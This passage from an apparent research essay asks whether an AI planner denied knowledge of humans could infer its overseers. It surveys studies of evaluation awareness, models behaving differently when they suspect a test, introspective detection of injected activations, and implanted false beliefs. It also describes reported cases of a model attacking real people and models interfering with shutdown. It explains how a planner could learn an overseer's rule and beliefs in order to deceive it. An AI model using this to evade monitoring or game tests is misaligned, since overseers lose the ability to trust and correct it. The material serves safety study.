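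In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the adaptation test itself. The test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, but Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can appear in a causal diagram with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that has them.

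Suppose each vessel, including the stronger ones, carries a chip with its pressure rating, and the relay reads the chip and sets its threshold accordingly. If the planner regards the rating as part of how the world responds to an interruption, the relay has adapted and passes the test. But if the planner regards it as another input to the relay, the relay has followed the same fixed rule throughout. To tell the relay from an operator, the planner would need a change that the chip does not record, such as a hairline crack in the vessel.

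MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer and is hard to apply in practice. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. For a mouse with two possible moves, the measure runs from 0 to 0.69, the score of a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Goals that are easy to reach tend to give lower scores, because success is then weaker evidence of trying. On a small grid with a cliff, the score of an optimal route fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. By the same reasoning, if vessels seldom burst whatever anyone does, a clean safety record is poor evidence that the interrupter wants to prevent bursts.

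This measure also requires experiments. An investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would have achieved, because observation alone does not reveal this. A planner has an advantage over most outside observers, since it can use its world model to simulate what would have happened if nobody had interrupted a given heating. The simulation is only as accurate as the model, and knowing how often steps are interrupted is not enough to predict what would have happened without the interruption. MacDermott and colleagues also concede that their score can change with circumstances. They suggest that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate real goals from those that merely fit the data so far.

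Other critics doubt there is an objective answer for the planner to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices the observer makes, including where to draw the system's boundary and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The planner could draw the boundary around the stop button, the button and its operator, or the whole safety department. A gas alarm adapts if any response to gas counts as adaptation, but not if adapting requires it to respond differently under the same conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. An interrupter might likewise want to save the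 vessel, the technician or the insurance premium, and the log may fit all three equally well.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also raises a practical difficulty about agents that respond to each other. Two mice are looking for the same cheese, and each can watch the other move. If one sees its rival head away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival faces the same problem. In a competitive setting, the computation needed to solve such problems exactly grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, if a planner runs odd experiments to see which ones get stopped, its operators may become suspicious and interrupt harmless steps too. That would make it harder to tell which interruptions are responses to hazards and which are responses to the planner.

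*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also argues that a definition that infers agency from behaviour alone is circular, because outward behaviour can mislead about what happens inside a system. The planner has no access to the inside of its interrupter, so it cannot meet a standard that requires more than behaviour.

These are serious objections to a science of agency, but they do little to help the ban work. The planner needs accurate predictions about steps it has not yet run, and it can make them without settling what an agent really is. It will tend to use the agent hypothesis if that hypothesis predicts those steps better than any fixed rule it can find. But it may not need the hypothesis. In one example, Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose actions a human can override, and they represent the override as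 a chance variable with no goals. The agent does better if it takes account of how the override works, but it can do so without treating the human as an agent. Similarly, the planner can do just as well with the table of rates while the laboratory's equipment and procedures stay the same.

### How readily a reasoner suspects an agent

When the evidence fits an alarm and an operator equally well, the planner's conclusion depends on its prior, or how likely it thought each explanation was beforehand. Human infants appear to have a strong prior for agents. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a beanbag that a hidden experimenter had thrown over a wall and onto a stage. A human arm then reached onto the stage from either the same side as the beanbag or the opposite side. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. They looked for an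 average of 8.1 seconds when the arm came from the opposite side and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side, as if they had already inferred that someone was there.

With a toy train in place of the arm, the average looking times were 7.7 and 7.6 seconds, so the infants were not just expecting everything to come from the same side. They also did not look longer at an arm on the wrong side when the flying object was a furry puppet that they had already seen jump about by itself, and which therefore needed no one to throw it. A group of 10-month-olds who saw the beanbag responded like the older infants, with averages of 10.5 and 8.4 seconds.

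Saxe and her co-authors could not tell whether infants accepted a hand as a plausible cause because it has the right shape to throw a beanbag, because they often see hands move things, or because they already expect hands to pursue goals. *Knowing who dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007) found that infants also accepted an unfamiliar puppet without hands. This suggests that the hidden agent need not be human, as the objection requires. But infants spend their first year surrounded by people, so the experiments cannot show that a reasoner with no experience of agents would make the same inference.

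Irregular events also seem to prompt it, at least in slightly older children. In *The invisible hand*, Wu, Muentener and Schulz (2013) showed toddlers a box on which a red handle produced a lollipop and a green handle produced a toy cake. After three rounds, the experimenters either changed the order of the handles or swapped their effects. They then revealed a hand holding the lollipop. Toddlers aged 18 to 24 months looked at the hand for 13.7 seconds if only the order had changed and 8.2 seconds if the handles had become unreliable. This suggests that the unreliable handles had led them to expect a hidden cause. Toddlers aged 12 to 17 months showed no clear difference. A hazardous step that is interrupted 16% of the time is unreliable in much the same way. But Wu and colleagues tested no cause other than a hand, so the toddlers might have accepted a hidden mechanism just as readily.

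A strong prior for agents also produces false alarms. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds watched a mechanical claw that blocked an agent's goal, helped with it, or made the same movements without helping or harming anyone. They treated the claw as an agent only when it had blocked the goal. Interruptions block the planner's goals, so a planner with this bias would mistake faulty relays for overseers. A planner trained on human writing might well pick up the bias, but nothing suggests that one trained on chemistry would have it.

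Orseau and colleagues chose to give agents and devices equal prior weight, but a planner that has met only physical causes might give agents much less. How long this would delay it in inferring an overseer depends on how often the laboratory changes. Each time the interrupter adapts to something new, a fixed rule needs another exception. If an exception takes ten bits to write down, and a rule's prior weight halves with every bit, each exception makes the rule about a thousand times less probable. An agent hypothesis that predicted the adaptation needs no exception, so two such changes would cancel prior odds of a million to one against an agent.

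This assumes that the planner can consider the agent hypothesis. If it considers only simple devices, such as tables of rates, no amount of evidence will lead it to an agent. If any computer program counts as a device, the exclusion is much weaker, because some programs contain a routine that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description, the length of that routine. Suppose the routine takes 1,000 bits. At ten bits per exception, the planner would need to see about 100 separate adaptations before including the routine made the overall description shorter, and few laboratories change that often. But a planner already uses such a routine to plan. If its world model can draw on that routine, the planner can get the idea of an agent with very few extra bits, from its own case and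 without any data about people.

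## What current models notice about tests and interventions

A planner could get the idea of an agent from its own case but might not apply it to its overseers. The closest measurements come from language models, which learn from human writing, including writing about AI testing, and so already have the concept of an overseer, which the ban would withhold from the planner. Their results therefore give a rough upper limit on what the planner would notice. If a model that has read about overseers misses the signs of one, an equally able planner that has never heard of overseers would probably miss them too.

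A high detection rate can be misleading, because a model that treats every task as a test will recognise every test but also mistake all its real work for tests. To judge what a model can detect, researchers also need its false-alarm rate on real use, but many published figures cover only tests.

### Asking a model whether it is in a test

In an early measurement, Needham and colleagues gave a model the record of an interaction and asked it whether the interaction was an evaluation (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Souly, Kirk and colleagues reused these questions at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and added a direct comparison between real and simulated work (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

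The researchers used records of AISI staff working with the coding assistant Claude Code as examples of real work. A language model summarised the tasks, and the researchers reran them in a simulation where another model played the user and made up the results of every command. They then showed a model one real record and one simulated record and asked which was more likely to be the evaluation. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

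The models were much better at recognising a test when it involved an unusual task. In one set of scenarios, a model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models could reliably tell these scenarios from the staff's ordinary coding, and in their reasoning they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter. They were recognising the kind of task, not flaws in the simulation, so they might well have mistaken a real task with equally high stakes for a test.

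A direct question also suggests the answer, because a model that had not thought about testing has to consider it once asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 similarly warns that a model reasoning at length about whether it was in a test may reach a conclusion it had not reached while doing the task.

### Mentions that nobody asked for

Souly and colleagues therefore also counted how often models brought up testing unprompted, in their answers or written reasoning. A forum overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, gives similar counts from earlier audits. The highest figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

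| Model | Setting | What researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behavioural audits | Awareness put into words | 1–3% | *where we are on evaluation awareness* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behavioural audits | Awareness put into words | 10–15% | *where we are on evaluation awareness* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotage scenarios | Any mention of a possible test | 26.5%, or 36.3% with reasoning | Souly and colleagues |
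| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | Sabotage scenarios | Any mention of a possible test | 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | AISI test before launch | Considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网科技 |

These figures do not form a single trend, because the settings and definitions differ. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 alone range from 10% to 36%. How often a model mentions testing is a poor guide to how well it can recognise a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at recognising tests when asked. GPT-5 never mentioned testing in the sabotage scenarios, but Souly and colleagues could not see its reasoning.

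A model can also mention that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the task were real. How informative the 96% figure is depends on how often Mythos 5.2 has the same thought during real work. The thought would raise the odds of being in a test by only 7% if it occurred in 90% of real tasks, but would multiply them by 19 if it occurred in 5%.

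Some remarks are more specific than a general suspicion. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. That remark is about what the overseers can see, which is part of the detail the objection's third claim requires.

A model that wrongly concludes it is being tested can do real damage. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its false belief can't fully explain what it did.

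### Awareness that stays out of the text

A model can represent a test internally without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5 with two measures of internal activity. The first was a probe. Researchers recorded the model's activity on prompts that mentioned testing or monitoring and on matched prompts that did not, and used the difference as a signature of awareness. The second was a natural language autoencoder, which translates internal activity into text. A grader then checked that text for signs that the model was thinking about a test. Anthropic also asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the interaction was an evaluation.

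Anthropic compared audits of the model with real coding sessions inside the company. The probe measured about as much awareness in audits built from real sessions as in real work, but the autoencoder and the follow-up question both showed markedly more in the audits. The measures agreed only weakly with each other. Anthropic suggests that awareness may have several aspects, or that the measures may be noisy or flawed. All of them rose as scenarios became more suspicious, so they do seem to track something real.

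Written mentions can also become more common without much change in awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often in audits than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and changes in their phrasing than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Conversely, the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that work on a Mythos model's internal activity showed it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no sign of either in its reasoning.

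In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model could have been more careful because it suspected a test, or less careful because it thought nothing was real.

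### Learning to expect a grader

Training can make evaluation awareness more common. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, compared early and late versions of a model from one long run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

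Anthropic found something similar while training a slightly different version of Mythos 5. In some coding tasks, the grader was another model, and the risk that Mythos 5 would learn to exploit it was high. Internal signs that Mythos 5 was thinking about a grader became more common in these tasks during training. Its written reasoning also referred more often to guidelines or instructions that appeared nowhere in the task. Anthropic found few internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader during real use inside the company.

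The model also used this representation. When researchers suppressed it, the model earned less reward and less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or said it had followed the user's instructions. This mostly affected presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

This result resembles the objection more closely than the others do. Rewards depended on what the grader preferred, so a model that represented the grader could get more reward, much as a laboratory planner schedules better if it can predict interruptions. But the model had already read about graders, and training may only have taught it when to use that knowledge. A planner without the concept of a grader would have the same incentive to predict its rewards, but it might do so with a list of which actions are rewarded.

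### Knowing that there is a test and knowing what it is for

The objection treats discovering an overseer and discovering details about it as separate claims, and OpenAI researchers have found a difference between the two in practice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often said the evaluation was testing something it wasn't.

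Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the objective shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A planner under the ban that correctly inferred an overseer but knew nothing of its aims would be in the same position as the agents told only that they were in an evaluation.

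A newer model seems to respond to a smaller hint. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. One added line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. It suggests that a more capable model can work out what the testers want from much less information.

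Some current models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, but that behaviour is evidence about their motives more than about what they can detect.

### Changes to internal activity

Overseers can alter a model's internal activity without changing anything it reads. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice such changes. In one example, Lindsey subtracted Claude Opus 4.1's activity on a control prompt from its activity on text in capital letters, which left a pattern that represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it said it detected nothing.

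The model gave this answer before the injection had affected its text. The timing matters because a model that keeps writing about shouting could infer from its own words that something is wrong, without any access to its internal activity. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best network layer and injection strength, and other models did so less often.

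How useful such a report would be to the model depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common injections are. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and wrongly reports one in 1% of trials without an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, 95% of its reports are correct. If only one conversation in a thousand contains an injection, 2% are correct. A planner whose overseers rarely altered its activity would need an extremely low false-alarm rate for its reports to be reliable.

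The models in these experiments also had a great deal of help. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, uses a prompt in which a researcher tells the model that they can inject thoughts into its neural activity and will do so on half of the trials. The model only has to recognise an event that the prompt has already explained, whereas a planner under the ban would have to come up with that explanation itself.

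Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the planner's situation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and in the next turn the model disowned it. When Lindsey repeated the test and also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. In the first test, the model could apparently tell that the word was not its own by comparing the reply with its earlier internal state, but it called the word an accident and did not attribute it to anyone. A laboratory planner that found an unexpected command in its log could likewise conclude that it had malfunctioned.

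Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation. The models were also trained on many human descriptions of introspection, which they could imitate. The control trials help rule out simple imitation as an explanation for correct detections, but not for the details that models add, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

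### False facts in the training data

Developers can also train a model on documents that present a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined how deeply models believe claims implanted this way, and whether they recognise the documents as synthetic. Before training, a Llama model rated most sets of documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with an explicit warning that they were. It still adopted the false beliefs when researchers trained it on the documents.

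Training on a document adjusts a model's weights so that the model predicts the text better, and this can change its beliefs even if it suspects the document is synthetic. Training also seems to weaken that suspicion, since the trained models rated documents about their own implanted facts as more realistic than the original model did. Revising the documents several times to improve them barely changed the original Llama's ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the revised versions as more synthetic.

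A planner that runs experiments can also notice an intervention by comparing what it learned with what it measures. If developers gave the laboratory planner a false boiling point for a solvent, it would find the error the first time the solvent boiled early. But a typing mistake would explain one wrong number just as well as deception would. The planner would have more reason to suspect a purpose if it found twenty wrong numbers that all made the same dangerous reaction look impossible, because random mistakes would rarely form such a pattern.

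### An experiment without the concept of an overseer

All these studies used models trained on human text, so they cannot show whether a model infers an overseer from the evidence or matches the evidence to descriptions of AI testing that it has already read. The high rates for unusual, high-stakes tasks would fit the second explanation well, since fictional and published tests of AI often involve such tasks.

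To isolate the inference, researchers could train planners from scratch in a simulated laboratory, with no text, images or records of people. A program with the goal of preventing burst vessels would interrupt one group, adapting whenever the equipment changed. A fixed rule would interrupt the other group equally often at first but would never adapt. After several equipment changes, the researchers would introduce a danger new to both groups and have the planners bet on whether a step would be interrupted. Planners that had inferred a goal should expect an interruption, while those that had learned only a fixed rule, or a pattern such as "interruptions fall after new vessels arrive", should not.

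Another group of planners would need the same training plus human text. If they bet correctly after two changes of equipment, and the planners without text needed fifty, the difference would measure how much the concept of an overseer helps. The researchers would also need to check the bets of planners whose interruptions came from the fixed rule. If these planners also expected an interruption at every new danger, they would be inferring overseers that did not exist.

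The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* had no human text to learn from, but those environments measure how an agent behaves around an off-switch, not what it infers about whoever controls the switch. Researchers could also run a cheaper experiment by training a language model on data from which only writing about AI and testing has been removed. This would show whether a model can use general knowledge of people to work out that someone is testing it, though a planner under a strict ban would know much less about people.

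## Rebuilding a picture of the overseers from what is left

The objection's claim about detail covers three levels of knowledge that a planner might have about its overseers. It might know only that an overseer exists, it might also know the overseer's rule for which steps to stop, or it might know how the overseer's mind works, including what the overseer can see, believes and tends to miss. Knowing the rule is enough to avoid some interruptions, for example by keeping a vessel just below the pressure at which operators step in. To deceive operators skilfully, the planner has to predict what they will believe, so it needs some knowledge of their minds.

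### Evidence of a presence, a rule and a mind

| What the planner knows | Example in the laboratory | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer exists | Whatever stops the heatings is trying to prevent bursts | A change of equipment after which an agent and a fixed rule would act differently |
| The overseer's rule | It stops heatings above 90% of the pressure limit | Many heatings on either side of 90% |
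| The overseer's mind | It trusts the gauge and never looks at the vessel | Heatings in which the gauge is wrong |

As the example of the stronger vessels showed, the planner can detect an adaptive interrupter quickly. A simple rule is also easy to learn. Suppose operators stop every heating above some pressure and never make exceptions. A planner that chooses the pressure can halve the range of possible thresholds with each heating, so ten heatings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. If the planner only reads a log of 500 heatings at evenly spread pressures, it can still locate the threshold to within about 0.4% of the range. Real operators make exceptions, but every hazardous step still gives the planner some evidence about their rule, whether or not they stop it.

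Minds are harder to learn about, because when people's beliefs are accurate, the facts alone predict their actions just as well. While the gauge works, "operators stop a heating when the pressure is high" and "operators stop a heating when they believe the pressure is high" make the same predictions. They differ only when operators are mistaken. If operators misjudge one hazardous step in a hundred, the log contains about five mistakes, and each may have a different cause. The planner could get more evidence by making harmless steps look dangerous, but each test would be a small deception that the operators might notice.

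The record of interruptions also contains little information in total. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If operators interrupt a share p of all steps, the outcome of each step carries on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.01 that is 0.081 bits per step, or about 808 bits for 10,000 steps. Knowing which steps are hazardous accounts for about 284 of these. The remaining 524 would fit in 66 bytes, about the memory that a short sentence takes up. They are the most that the planner can learn from the interruptions about everything else, from faulty relays to the staff rota and the operators' habits.

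### How far a few bits can go

Yudkowsky argues in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that limits of this kind offer little reassurance. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, about one star per second, timed so that the changes reach Earth in sequence. People treat each change as one bit, and they have received 4,194,304 bits when the changes stop after a month and a half.

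They soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, so they arrange the message as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Neighbouring cells resemble each other more in one direction than in the other, which would be odd for an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, they are left with two theories. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' predictions on the other 224, to guard against theories that fit only the data they were built on.

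A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, fit the projection theory and rule out the leading automata. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate. By the fifth, people can predict almost everything they receive.

The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for its developers. Millennia later, the grids show tentacled creatures trying to teach people a word for "rock". People conclude that the senders are not very bright, work out how such creatures could have evolved, and guess at their psychology. They persuade the senders to provide internet access, and the senders never suspect anything.

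Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict a 1. With probability p, the bit is a 1 and eliminates the other 1 − p. With probability 1 − p, it is a 0 and eliminates p. The expected loss is therefore

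2p(1 − p),

which is at most one half. Twenty bits that each halve the field can single out one hypothesis in a million. (A laboratory step with a 1% chance of interruption does much worse, since it eliminates only about 2% on average.)

This limit is very generous. A program that computes general relativity might take a few thousand bits, and a single photograph contains millions. Yudkowsky therefore claims that a perfect reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

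titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The reply grants that the first few frames would teach a strong reasoner a lot, perhaps including that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. But the returns then fall quickly. Frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000, and a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera.

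Many theories also fit the same frames. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Attraction between masses looks like a poor explanation at first, since two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. The force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such attraction in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with very heavy balls and shield it from moving air. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident, so a reasoner limited to ordinary footage won't have it, however clever it is.

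titotal then reveals that both pictures in the reply, an apple and a patch of grass, are computer graphics. Neither program included general relativity, so a reasoner that deduced it from those images would have made a mistake.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky claims only that the theory would be under consideration, while titotal denies that it would become probable. Deception depends on the probability, because a planner can safely rely on "the operator never looks at the vessel" if it is 95% sure of it, but not if it has merely listed it among a thousand possibilities.

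Yudkowsky is right that counting bits gives developers no real assurance. Even 524 bits could in principle distinguish between more hypotheses than there are atoms in the universe. But the ideal reasoner in his argument considers every computable hypothesis, and no real planner can do that. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion of them each second would take about 40,000 years to test them all, and each additional ten bits would make the search about a thousand times longer.

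Capable planners build new hypotheses from parts that have worked before, so the planner could base the agent hypothesis on its own planning routine. But it could not learn from that routine that operators get tired, skim long logs or trust a familiar colleague, because none of this follows from having goals and making plans.

Finding structure in data is also easier than finding out what the structure means. A person can compress a file of sensor readings by noticing that every fifth number changes slowly, without learning whether that number is a temperature or a distance. The laboratory planner might likewise discover that interruptions are rarer during one eight-hour block of each day without knowing why. The cause could be tired operators, a more relaxed supervisor or a schedule that puts easy experiments at night.

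Yudkowsky also concedes that a bit carries no information about anything it is not correlated with. Suppose operators who watch a camera would act differently from operators who watch only the gauge in one hazardous step in 2,000. A log of 500 hazardous steps has only a 22% chance of including a step where the difference could show. If it includes none, even a very intelligent planner cannot tell from the log which kind of operator it has.

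*That Alien Message* is consistent with this restriction. People in the story work out the physics from the grids alone, but they infer the senders' psychology only after watching the senders move, make signs and give lessons. They also already have sciences of evolution and psychology. A strict ban would withhold both the footage of the senders and these sciences. The story is therefore a better argument against relying on a planner's ignorance when the planner talks to its overseers than when it only sees its steps interrupted.

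### Where information about people gets in

In practice, a planner under the ban would have evidence beyond the record of interruptions, including human artefacts. The laboratory's glovebox has a pair of glove ports, whose height and spacing suggest the size and shape of whoever uses them. Timestamps in a log may show that manual interruptions become rare for two days in every seven, a cycle that no ordinary chemical process has.

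The choice of tasks is another source of evidence about the overseers. A planner that has to find better solid ionic conductors year after year might infer that somebody wants better batteries. If its instructions always exclude compounds that block a particular enzyme, it might infer that whoever handles the products depends on that enzyme. These inferences reveal something about the overseers' bodies and aims but very little about what they believe.

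Answers and scores used for training can reveal more. Christiano considered leaks inevitable. He thought that a question-answering system could learn how people divide up the world from its training answers, since every approved answer is an example of a description that people accept. Developers can't withhold those answers without giving up the training. The laboratory planner's score reveals less about people because it comes from a conductivity meter. If people graded the planner's reports instead, it could learn about them from their grades.

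Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a leak of this kind in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a language model, talkie, on English text from before 1931, then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well it followed instructions. An earlier, smaller version of talkie picked up the modern habit of answering in listicles from this feedback, although the feedback consisted only of judgements on its own answers. Cleaning data can also cause leaks. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts into old texts.

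Christiano distrusted secrecy for reasons beyond the number of leaks. Cryptographers expect an attacker to learn how a cipher works and rely only on a secret key, which they can replace. Developers can't replace facts about people after a leak, so those facts are more like the cipher's design. Small risks therefore accumulate. If a fact about the overseers has a 2% chance of leaking each month, the planner has a 70% chance of learning it within five years. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people and its own training very well, and would have returned to hiding information only if other approaches had failed.

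This is a strong argument against relying on a ban alone. It gives less reason to expect that the planner will come to understand its overseers, because the information that leaks might be limited to details such as glove sizes and weekends.

### Reading preferences from a room

A single snapshot of a place can show what the people who use it want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she avoided it on purpose.

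Their algorithm considers every history that could have produced the room as the robot finds it. For each set of preferences that Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of those histories:

P(room | preferences) = Σ P(history | preferences).

The sum covers only histories that end in the observed room. The algorithm then picks the preferences that make the room most probable. It assumes that Alice usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when the options are about equally good.

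Suppose that an Alice who doesn't care about vases would have broken this one in half of the possible histories, and an Alice who does care would never have broken it. The intact vase doubles the odds that she cares. Ten such vases in separate places would multiply the odds by about a thousand.

In small simulated rooms, the robot inferred that it should avoid both a vase and a toy train. It also inferred a task nobody had given it. When it found two apples in a basket near some trees, it concluded that Alice wanted apples and began to pick them. In another room, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running, so the robot inferred that it should use the remaining battery to keep the train going.

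The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. Even a careless Alice would have left that vase intact, so its survival was no evidence about her, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. The robot did avoid the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes that passed the vase.

Mistakes about how long Alice had been active also changed what the robot inferred. A robot that assumed she had taken only one or two actions remained unsure what she wanted. One that assumed she had been active for 100 time steps concluded that she didn't much like apples, because she could have picked many more than two.

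Shah and colleagues told the algorithm that a human had acted in the room, so the robot did not have to discover this. They also told it how the room responds to actions and which features might matter. They explain that without knowing how the room works, it would be hard to tell whether a person had caused a given feature. Assuming that a human acted in the room can also mislead the algorithm. People want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

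A planner under the ban would have to supply these inputs itself. It could get the dynamics from a good model of physics and somebody who acted from the agent hypothesis. With both, it could see that a laboratory always keeps oxidisers and solvents in separate cabinets and infer that someone wants them apart. Knowing something about the overseers' goals would then help it predict their rule in new situations.

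The planner would still not know what its overseers believe. The algorithm's Alice always sees the room as it is and errs only by sometimes picking a worse action, so she can't overlook a vase or misread a gauge. A planner that reasoned about its overseers in this way could not represent the mistaken beliefs that a deceiver exploits.

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, reports that reinforcement learning agents can pick up human preferences without an algorithm designed for it. After the agents trained among simulated humans, their networks contained information about what those humans wanted. Wichers adds that an agent would not learn such preferences in an environment with no real or simulated humans. This favours domains without people, although an environment is not entirely without people if operators keep interrupting the agent.

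### Working out facts that developers left out

Developers who delete every explicit statement of a fact may leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by further training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In one task, the training documents contained only noisy distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337", which was really Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from it, so no single distance revealed much about its location.

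Each GPT-3.5 model was trained on about 5,000 such documents for each of five hidden cities. The researchers then asked it to name the cities, without showing it the documents again or letting it write out any reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the answer, for instance to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

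Another task is closer to learning an interruption rate. The models trained on individual coin flips, and the researchers tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Making that distinction with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of documents was enough. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by whether the probability they gave to "80%" was high or low.

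The models did worst at a task in which the hidden cause was never named. Each document showed three inputs and outputs of one of two arithmetic functions, without identifying the function. The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick out the two functions, they did only somewhat better than chance. Evidently a model can predict well from a hidden structure that it can't describe. The laboratory planner would be in a similar position, since nothing in its log is labelled "overseer".

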